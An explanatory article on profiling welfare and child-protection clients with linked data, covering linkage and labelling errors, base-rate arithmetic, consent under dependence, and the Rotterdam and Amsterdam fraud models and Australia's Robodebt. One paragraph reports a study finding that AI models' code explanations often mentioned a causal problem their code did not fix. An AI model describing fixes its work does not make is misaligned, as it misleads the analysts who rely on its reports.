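# Profiling vulnerable people with digital data in social services: errors, consent and privacy

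## How social services build profiles, and why mistakes and consent matter more there

Social services are the public agencies and charities that pay benefits, protect children, shelter homeless people, care for people who are old or ill, and distribute aid. Nearly all of them ration something, such as money, beds or caseworkers' time, and many also look for fraud or abuse. To do either, staff have to make judgements about people they barely know. Profiling means using data about a person to infer or predict something about them, such as that a family needs help or that a benefit claim is probably false. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, links its recent growth to computerised records, which analysts can now join across health, education, police, income and housing. Profiling has also grown because governments have moved from services for everyone towards services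 for selected families, which means someone has to choose the families.

Profiles draw on four kinds of data. Administrative records are those an office keeps to do its work, such as payments, school attendance, hospital visits and arrests. Caseworkers' notes hold a client's history and the worker's account of each meeting. Staff write them to track a case and brief colleagues, and the notes become administrative data only when somebody extracts and pools their contents, as *Child welfare worker perspectives on documentation and case recording practices in Canada* explains. Sensor readings come from devices in a home or on a body, such as a motion detector in a hallway. Phone data are the operator's log of calls, texts, top-ups and the masts that carried them. Apart from the sensor readings, most of these data were collected for other purposes, so profiling usually involves reusing them,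 which is called secondary use.

### From a phone call to a decision

Suppose a neighbour rings a child-protection hotline about a mother and her son. A worker must decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report) or close the report ("screen it out"), and the agency has a model to help with that decision.

The mother's file goes back some years and includes a yes/no box for drug use. Munro cites Gillingham's complaint that with such boxes, a parent who sometimes smokes marijuana once the children are in bed gets the same tick as one who injects heroin every day. Professionals also disagree about what counts as maltreatment, so part of the file depends on who filled it in.

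The next step is data linkage, which joins records about one person from separate services. This is easy in Scandinavia, where each resident has a single number for all official purposes. The guidance document *GUILD* points out that schools, hospitals and the tax office in the UK each use a different number. Linkage there has to rely on names, birth dates and postcodes. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) describes two methods. The first uses fixed rules, which might require date of birth, sex and postcode all to agree. It seldom joins the records of two different people, but it often fails to join two records of one person who has moved. The second, probabilistic linkage, adds up the evidence for and against a match. Agreement on date of birth counts for more than agreement on sex, because strangers share a sex about half the time,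 and each disagreement counts against a match. A missed match could hide the treatment the mother completed, and a false match could add another woman's arrest to her record.

These matching errors affect some groups more than others. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage*, which joined mental-health records from South East London to hospital and death records, found that white patients' records were more likely to match than those of patients of any other recorded ethnicity. In Indiana, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, compared software with human reviewers' judgments on 62,000 pairs of health records. The software found between 70% and 97% of the true matches, depending on the age group and the database, and did worse where personal details were missing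 or in conflict. Both studies concern patients, but a welfare office has little reason to expect fewer errors, since its clients include many people who move often and lack papers.

Analysts train the model to predict a recorded past outcome, called the label. The hotline worker wants to know whether the boy will come to harm if nobody intervenes, but no database records that. A database may instead record whether someone reported the same child again, or whether the agency removed the child from home. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, explain how these outcomes differ from harm. People may report a child again when there has been no harm, or fail to report harm that continues, and they report poor families and families of colour more often at the same underlying risk. The data include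 removals only for reports that the agency chose to investigate. Models of homelessness have a similar problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a model whose label is the use of shelters and other homelessness services misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas.

The agency's past decisions distort the label too. Suppose 40 of 100 families who look alike on paper would come to harm without help. The agency investigated half of the 100, and its help prevented harm in 15 of the 20 families in that half who would otherwise have come to harm. The records therefore show harm in 25 of the 100 families, and a model fitted to them estimates the risk at 25%, but the worker needs to know the risk without help, which is 40%. The more harm the agency prevented, the lower the model's estimate for similar families, and the more likely an agency relying on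 it is to turn them away.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) write the quantity the worker needs as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a family with recorded features X. The naive model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the agency's past practice. One fix is to train only on cases where the agency did not intervene. This works if nothing outside the record influenced both the agency's choice and the outcome, a condition that fails if a screener acted on the panic in a caller's voice. Zhang and Coston asked eleven AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for such a predictor. Without a hint, none of the six older models' answers for child welfare handled the problem, and 23% of the five newer models' answers did. In 57% of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix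 it. Full instructions raised the success rate to 99–100%, so the main risk is an analyst who does not know what to ask for.

Software then searches past cases for patterns associated with the label. Some of these patterns rely on proxies, which are recorded facts that stand in for others. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania links data from 21 administrative sources, including jail bookings and publicly funded mental-health and drug services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports a concern that appearing in these records indicates poverty more than anything else. If a mother pays for a private therapist, the records don't include that treatment. The past cases are also a skewed sample of families. Munro cites an estimate that only 10% of maltreatment cases in England reach the authorities, and low-income families and ethnic minorities are over-represented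 among those that do.

For each new report, the model produces a risk score that ranks the case by how likely the labelled outcome is. Managers set a threshold, and the system flags every case above it. A lower threshold flags more endangered children but also more families who pose no danger. No threshold avoids error altogether, a point conceded in an ethical analysis for Allegheny County (2019).

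The hotline worker now sees the score and acts. Human review, in which a person checks the output before it affects anyone, is the last chance to catch a mistake, but it works poorly if the worker trusts the score too much. Drawing on psychological research, Munro (2004) writes in *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments* that once people have judged a family, they tend to notice what fits the judgement. An agency that fears blame for a child's death has a further motive to treat the score as certain, because its staff can then show that they followed procedure. Experience doesn't reliably correct the model either, because if the boy goes into care on the strength of a high score, nobody learns whether he would have been safe at home.

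### How often a flag is right

A yes/no flag has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a person the model flags correctly, and a false positive is one it flags wrongly. A false negative is a person it should have flagged but didn't, and a true negative is one it correctly doesn't flag. How many people fall into each group depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population for whom the predicted outcome is true.

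In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with a base rate of 2%, there are 200 true cases. A model correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | True cases (200) | Everyone else (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,140) | 160 true positives | 980 false positives |
| Not flagged (8,860) | 40 false negatives | 8,820 true negatives |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are right, or about 14%. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly, is therefore about 86%. In the notation of probability theory the calculation is

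P(true case | flag) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14.

A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the model classifies 89.8% of people correctly. A model that flagged nobody would manage 98%.

The flag has some value. A flagged person is seven times as likely to be a true case as a person picked at random, and fewer than one in 200 unflagged people is a true case. The model may be a good way to decide whom to call first if the agency responds with a friendly phone call. But if the agency stops payments to everyone flagged, it wrongs 980 people in order to reach 160 true cases.

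Most people get this calculation wrong. Munro's 2004 article describes research in which doctors were given a similar problem, with a base rate of 20% and a test that caught 90% of true cases and correctly cleared 80% of the rest. The great majority said a positive result had a 70% to 90% chance of being right. The answer is 53%, since 18 of every 34 positives are true, and people find it far more easily when the problem uses whole numbers instead of percentages. Munro also discusses a real instrument for screening child-protection referrals, which caught 69% of true cases and correctly cleared 74% of the others. If 40% of referred families are abusive, 64% of the families it flags are abusive. In the general population, with a base rate of 0.4%, only about 1% of its flags would be right. An agency that moves a tool from screening hotline referrals to searching for families who might need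 early help is making roughly the same change in base rate.

The same arithmetic applies when caseworkers judge without a model. Statistical tools have generally outperformed expert judgement in other fields, and Munro thinks they probably do in child protection too, though there is little direct evidence there.

People have fewer ways to recover from a mistake in social services than they do elsewhere. A shopper whose bank blocks a card in error can ring the bank or pay another way. A family under investigation cannot switch to a different child-protection agency, and a claimant whose benefit stops may miss the rent before anyone hears the appeal. False negatives can do as much harm and are harder to notice, because a man who misses out on a bed when a model ranks him too low may never find out that it ranked him.

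### What "vulnerable" means

Laws and agencies often use "vulnerable" as a fixed label for certain groups, such as children, disabled people or asylum seekers, which staff can apply quickly. In *Vulnerable data subjects*, Malgieri and Niklas (2020) review the objection that the label itself stigmatises these people. England and Wales tried to address this objection in their law on protecting adults from abuse, where two Acts of 2014 replaced "vulnerable adult" with "adult at risk". But in *‘Adults at Risk’*, Pritchard-Jones (2018) finds that the new term relies on the same characteristics, even if the powers that go with it are better.

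The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues that everyone is vulnerable, as part of being human, in ways that change over their life. Critics reply that this overlooks injustices that particular groups suffer. Malgieri and Niklas prefer the bioethicist Florencia Luna's account, in which vulnerability has layers that depend on status, time and place. Most lists of vulnerable groups would include a wheelchair user, even one with a salary and a good lawyer. Few would include a healthy man of thirty who has only one shelter to go to tonight, although he cannot risk annoying its staff. His vulnerability comes from depending on the service, and much of it will go when he finds a flat.

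Profiling can itself make people more vulnerable. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, examine a journalist's request to use computer vision to count the children in commercial YouTube family videos, in support of stricter rules. To help protect the children from exposure, researchers would have had to find, extract and label their faces, exposing them again. A "vulnerable" marker in a shared welfare database raises the same difficulty, because it helps anyone with access find the people it marks, not only the caseworker deciding who needs a visit.

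### Agreement under dependence

Dependence affects consent as well as how much harm errors do. A woman arrives at a food distribution with two children and learns that she must give her fingerprints and phone number to register. Her signature on the form shows that she agreed, but if saying no would have left her children without food, she was in no position to refuse.

Pressure can also be less obvious. An applicant may suspect that leaving an optional question blank will count against her, or worry that the worker will record her as uncooperative. She also has little way of knowing who will use her answers in five years. Under European data-protection law, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the authority and the person, according to GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*.

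People who depend on a service can still consent to some things. A shelter resident who turns down a researcher's interview has made a free choice if he knew beforehand that he would keep his bed. Denying him any say because he is poor would be paternalistic.

Often, though, agencies do not rely on consent. In England, they can share confidential information without it if they fear that a child is suffering, or will probably suffer, significant harm. Munro's 2019 paper finds the law less settled when agencies pool data to identify families for preventive services, which can happen before anyone has made an allegation.

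### Intermediaries

The mother in the hotline example speaks to one worker, but other organisations may have contributed to her score. These intermediaries stand between a person and a service, and include software vendors, phone operators and hosts of shared databases. She has probably never dealt with any of them. The Council of Europe warns that combining health, financial and employment records can give the state a detailed picture of the most intimate parts of people's lives, and that data security risks increase when private vendors build or maintain the systems. Removing names before sharing the data gives only limited protection, because other details can still identify a person. In an example Munro takes from Korff and Georges, "a man" could be any of three and a half billion people, but a bearded, middle-aged Dutchman who lives near Cambridge might be one of three or four.

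Vendors also partly control what outsiders can learn about mistakes. Munro reports that many refuse to publish their algorithms, claiming they are intellectual property. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that nobody should take such claims at face value, because developers and the agencies that use their systems can use them to hide bias or poor work. They would start with error rates for each social group, which a vendor can disclose without revealing trade secrets, and would require a fuller explanation where the errors are lopsided. For the model in the worked example, that would mean publishing the four counts in the table for each group. An agency can fill in that table only to the extent that it later learns who the true cases were, and it often doesn't learn this for removals and missed cases.

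## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: scoring welfare recipients for investigation

Few agencies let outsiders see enough of a model to count its mistakes. Rotterdam and Amsterdam came close by giving their models to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, whose analyses are the main public evidence of how the models treated different groups. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Amsterdam built its model to screen new welfare applications and tried it on real applicants in 2023.

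Welfare recipients under investigation in Rotterdam might have to hand over bank statements or undergo a home visit, in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. For small errors, the city cut people's payments, demanded large sums back or ended their benefits.

### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

The consultancy Accenture helped build Rotterdam's model, which used 315 pieces of information about each recipient. Some were administrative data, such as age, sex, neighbourhood and number of children, and dozens recorded appointments and other dealings with the welfare office. Others were caseworkers' opinions, including remarks on a person's appearance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that these opinions also included judgements of how well someone coped with pressure and setbacks. Caseworkers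 were less likely to fill in fields such as "attitude" for people who spoke little Dutch, and for one profile that Lighthouse Reports tested, the blanks raised the score slightly.

The model was trained on past investigations, which the city had labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Yes" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so a recipient who forgot to report a new flatmate counted the same as one who hid a job. Rotterdam said the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it, according to the Dutch government's written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. Because the label included honest mistakes, the model strictly estimated the chance that an investigator would find something irregular.

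The past cases were also unrepresentative. The city had chosen some people at random, but it had investigated others because of anonymous tips, or because they belonged to a group under study, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the training records were labelled "yes", whereas investigators found irregularities in only about 21% of a random sample. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of welfare recipients but only 52 of the training records, or 0.4%. Age was still by far the most important input, and being young raised the score.

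The software built 500 decision trees from these records. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether the recipient is a woman, and each of Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions. Every route through a tree ends in a number. The software built the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. It then added up a recipient's 500 numbers and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. Some questions apply only to people with particular answers to earlier questions in the tree, so the same fact could change two people's scores by very different amounts.

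The city then ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of those at the top each year. It did not always investigate the same person two years in a row, so it could select people further down the list. For that reason, Lighthouse Reports counted the top 10% as high risk, as the city's own code did.

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that refers to the 21% rate in the random sample, about 32 of every 100 people the model picked would have had some irregularity, and the other 68 would have been investigated despite having none. In 1,000 investigations, the model would find about 105 more irregularities than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure supports, but random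 selection at least doesn't put one group under more suspicion than another.

### Changing one trait at a time

The model file allowed the journalists to score hypothetical people. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the training records, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference in the scores had to come from sex because nothing else differed. They repeated this for the other inputs, changing related ones together when a record would otherwise make no sense, such as being a parent and having two children. They also compared the men and women in the original records.

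These two comparisons can give different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their share of the records would predict. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came from other differences in parents' lives, such as past relationships. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average in the original records, but almost 0.02 higher when the journalists changed only sex. Some other difference, perhaps women's better Dutch, had offset part of the penalty for being female.

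Language had a larger effect. About 20 inputs measured it, and when the journalists set them all to poor Dutch, recipients were about 2.2 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group as when they set them all to good Dutch. One input held a numerical code for the recipient's language. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and these people were also over-represented among the high scorers. The effects of different traits also added up. When Lighthouse Reports changed everyone in the records into a migrant mother with money troubles and poor Dutch, they were more than five times as likely to face investigation as when it changed them into a single Dutch man with the opposite traits.

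These results do not show how often the model was wrong about each group. The city withheld the "yes" and "no" labels on privacy grounds, so the journalists could show that young people scored higher but not whether they broke the rules more often. If they did, a working model should rank them higher. The labels would not have settled the question either, because they partly reflect whom investigators had chosen to check. Some of the invented people were implausible, such as a recipient over 60 with a young child, though results on a second, artificial set of records were mostly similar. The tests also covered only the model of 2020 and 2021, one of several that Rotterdam produced by retraining each year.

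Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen the problems without such an experiment, by reading the list of inputs in light of the history of Dutch welfare policy. Several inputs recorded good reasons for not working, such as psychological problems or a medical exemption from job-hunting, and hardly any concerned conduct that amounts to fraud. Their method takes little effort and works before anyone has been scored, but it can't show how much a suspect input affects the score or in which direction. It is still good at exposing incomplete fixes, such as the city's removal of sex, spoken Dutch and psychological problems in 2021. The city kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth, which it defined as concerning mothers, so the age input could still have revealed a recipient's sex.

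### What Rotterdam disclosed, and what it let slip

Rotterdam scored recipients without relying on their consent, using the wide powers Dutch authorities have to process personal data, including sensitive characteristics, to fight welfare fraud. Recipients could not easily find out what the city had done with their data. In 2021 the city's own auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that recipients whom the city called in for a review could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. It also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results.

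Rotterdam accidentally gave journalists data on individual welfare recipients. In response to a freedom-of-information request, the city refused to release the training records but sent a web file with charts of each input. The journalists found rows of real recipients' data in the file's code. The rows held no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but each contained hundreds of other details that could still identify someone. The city said "this should not have happened" and reported the release to its privacy officer.

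It also asked the journalists to delete the data. They moved the file to a secure place, consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep it for their analysis and delete it after publication, relying on the journalism exemptions in European data-protection law. Their case for keeping the data is strong, since the experiments depended on those records. But details that people had given to a welfare office had now been used for payments, risk scores and journalism, and nobody had asked those people about any of it.

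In April 2021 the trade union federation FNV (2021) and a civil-rights group urged Rotterdam's council to halt the profiling until someone could establish whether it was lawful. A year earlier a court had ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) examines that ruling. Rotterdam suspended its model in mid-2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the inputs four times. The model's code included a script to check whether women, the young or residents of some districts were over-represented among the high scorers, but the city confirmed that staff had never used it.

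Rotterdam still defended the aim. Recipients must report changes in their income or household, and the longer an overpayment runs, the more they have to pay back. The city accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations. Its council adopted rules for algorithms in 2022, which the city has been revising (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). A second audit was less critical, according to the local-government news site Gemeente.nu.

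### Amsterdam's case for trying again

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, news broke that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city nevertheless had a reasonable case for the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing in more than half of them. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people". Officials wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that were justified. They projected savings of €2.4 million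 a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because applicants whose mistakes were found before the first payment would have nothing to repay.

The caseworkers had biases too. When the city examined their decisions, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than people without Dutch nationality. Agencies seldom test their staff's decisions this way before introducing a model, so they have nothing to compare the model with and can easily hold it to a standard their staff have never met.

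Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, added to the score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

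The training data covered 3,400 earlier investigations, labelled by whether investigators had judged the case "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports found that more than 50% of the records had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in daily practice. A threshold chosen on the training data will therefore flag far too many people in daily use. If half the people in the training data were true cases, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of being one, that score corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. The group as a whole had even odds, so the evidence in the file multiplied the odds by 1.27. If only 7% of new applicants are true cases, they start at odds of 7 to 93, and the same evidence gives an applicant a chance of about 9%. An applicant would need a score of about 0.94 to have a real chance of 56%.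 This calculation assumes that true cases look alike in both populations and that the caseworkers' 7% is correct, so the figures are only a guide.

### Counting the errors by nationality

European data-protection law stopped Amsterdam from giving the journalists individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's results, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier ones. But the method gave them the counts of right and wrong flags for each group, which Rotterdam had refused to supply.

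The first four rows of the following table give the figures for the original model. The last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
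| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Worth investigating (base rate) | about 47% | about 60% |
| Missed, as a share of those worth investigating (false negative rate) | about 56% | about 41% |

Combining the rows shows how many true cases the model misses. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flags 346, 137 of them wrongly. Those 137 are 25.86% of everyone who needed no investigation, so about 530 people needed none and the other 470 are true cases. The model flags 209 of these and misses 261. The same steps for 1,000 non-Dutch applicants give 597 true cases, of which the model flags 354 and misses 243.

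These results are for the model before the city tried to correct it, but Lighthouse Reports does not say which of its three datasets they come from: the training and test records, a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, or the live pilot of 2023. In the trial, the city found non-Dutch applicants about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which matches the ratio of 17.68 to 13.70. But the base rates of 47% and 60% look more like the training records, so the source is uncertain. Either way, the base rates do not show what share of Amsterdam's applicants do something wrong.

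Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure used. Among applicants whose papers were in order, it flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch, which looks like discrimination. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be correct, so an investigator judging the model by its flags could have concluded that it was too hard on Dutch applicants. The model also missed a larger share of the true cases among Dutch applicants.

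### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The disagreement between the rows has a mathematical cause. Take a group of N people in which a share p are true cases. Write FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and FDR for the false discovery rate. The model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. Among all its flags, wrong ones stand to right ones in the ratio FDR to 1 − FDR, so the number of wrong flags is

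pN × (1 − FNR) × FDR / (1 − FDR).

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this relation, in slightly different symbols, while studying a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It holds for any yes/no flag. If Amsterdam had given both groups a false discovery rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, then with base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rates would have been about 30% for Dutch applicants and 50% for non-Dutch ones. Equalizing the false positive rates would have made one of the other two rates differ between the groups. The shares flagged would also have differed, at about 39% and 50%.

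There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all the rates can be equal too. If prediction is perfect, every error rate is zero in both groups, although the model would still flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. A given score must mean the same chance of being a true case in each group, true cases must have the same average score in each group, and so must people who are not true cases. A method can meet all three only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and it can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those cases. The result applies whether caseworkers or software assign the scores.

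The equation rules out complete equality, but replacing a poor model with a better one may narrow the gaps at the same time. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The base rates are also uncertain. If past investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their judgments account for part of the difference between 47% and 60%.

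Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and the answer depends on what follows a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates where a flag only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates where it leads to detention. A welfare investigation falls between the two, because it is officially a second look but can involve a stranger coming to the recipient's home. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns against judging a model by false positive rates, because they change with the base rate even when the predictions are good. In some circumstances, making the predictions worse can lower a group's false positive rate.

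Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that each group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. The table shows a weakness in this choice. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants in that dataset had nothing wrong.

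### Reweighting the training data

In the first trial, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the software learns. The standard formula, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set it out, gives each record the weight

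(share of records in the group × share with the label) / (share with both).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, 600 are from Western nationals and 400 are from others. Of the 510 records worth investigating, 240 are non-Western, and each of those gets a weight of 0.40 × 0.51 / 0.24 = 0.85.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
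| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western records and 60% of the non-Western ones were labelled worth investigating. After weighting, the figure was 51% for both groups, so the data no longer contained a link between nationality and the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same four directions. On the trial data, the two groups had almost equal false positive shares, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

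The correction widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not looked at. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly. He argued that no test would cover every combination of characteristics.

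Ionescu and colleagues measured such drawbacks in 3,000 simulated datasets, where they knew the truth about every case. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but when the group with the higher base rate was a minority, about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more of that group's true cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. Their main concern was health care, where a missed case is a patient who goes without treatment. When a fraud model misses a case, the applicant avoids investigation, at least until the city finds the mistake and asks for its money back. The simulations also assume correct labels, which Amsterdam could not claim to have.

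### The pilot and its opponents

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but after six months they stopped taking part. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

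The error rates support them on that point. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. Even at the lower of the two false positive rates, 25.86%, the original model would wrongly flag about 250 of the other 970. The city could fairly answer that it was looking for mistakes of all kinds, which are more common than fraud. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were afraid of another scandal, a sensible fear given what had happened to the childcare parents. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but their members and staff would not be the ones investigated.

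The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement worker checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision.

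Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

The threshold readily explains the excess of flags, and a higher one would have helped, but the reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting corrects for a pattern in old records, and may overcorrect if new applicants don't share that pattern. Chance could also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group to compare. A longer trial might have distinguished between these explanations, and the team wanted about 12 more months. But the trial would have had to run on real applicants, and de Koning conceded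 that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register lists Smart Check as out of use. But the city last changed the entry in September 2025, and it still lists as an advantage that the model can pick out applications better than staff can.

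Several people quoted in the Pulitzer Center story think the decision did not address the harder problem. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that the city had returned to a manual process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the manual process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the rules that make recipients document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Amsterdam has promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

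## Australia and South Africa: data matching that misjudged people's income

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with the tax office's records, and demanded money where the two did not match. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, misjudged hundreds of thousands of people using simple division. South Africa matches data to decide who gets its Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment for adults with almost no income. Both systems applied a fixed rule to linked records, unlike the fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, which learned from past cases. Each rule could make people look better off than they were.

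### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a much longer period. The department spread the tax office's total evenly over that period, a method known as income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Beach (2026) describes this process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the second of two settlements.

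Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, claims benefit and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, leaves benefit and works for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. The tax office records $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. Suppose also that the rules cut benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

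| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Cut in benefit per fortnight | $0 | 0.50 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | 13 × $425 = $5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation shows a debt of $5,525.

Averaging gives the right total for someone on benefit all year with steady pay, and it can do so even when pay varies somewhat. Under the same rule, a man who earns $400 in half his fortnights and $600 in the other half should lose $125 in each lower-paid fortnight and $225 in each higher-paid one. Averaging takes $175 every fortnight, which comes to the same total. The method gives the wrong total when people move on and off benefit, or swing between no pay and full-time pay. Those patterns are common among people who claim unemployment benefits, so the error was likely to affect many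 of the people the scheme checked.

### Who had to prove what

When two records didn't match, it was fair for the department to ask the person to explain the difference. But if the explanation was missing or insufficient, the department decided that the person owed the money. This reversed the usual burden of proof, which requires whoever claims a debt to show that it exists. The woman in the example would have needed payslips or bank statements to show when she earned her $26,000. If she had thrown them away, or had moved and never saw the letter, she would have owed $5,525 by default.

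The department could use the match to start an inquiry, but it had no legal basis for treating the average as proof. Some people replied with their real earnings, and the department calculated their debts from those. They get nothing from the second settlement because their debts were not based on averaging. Five people objected to this exclusion, one of them citing the "pain and anguish" of those who had done nothing wrong, but the judge considered it fair.

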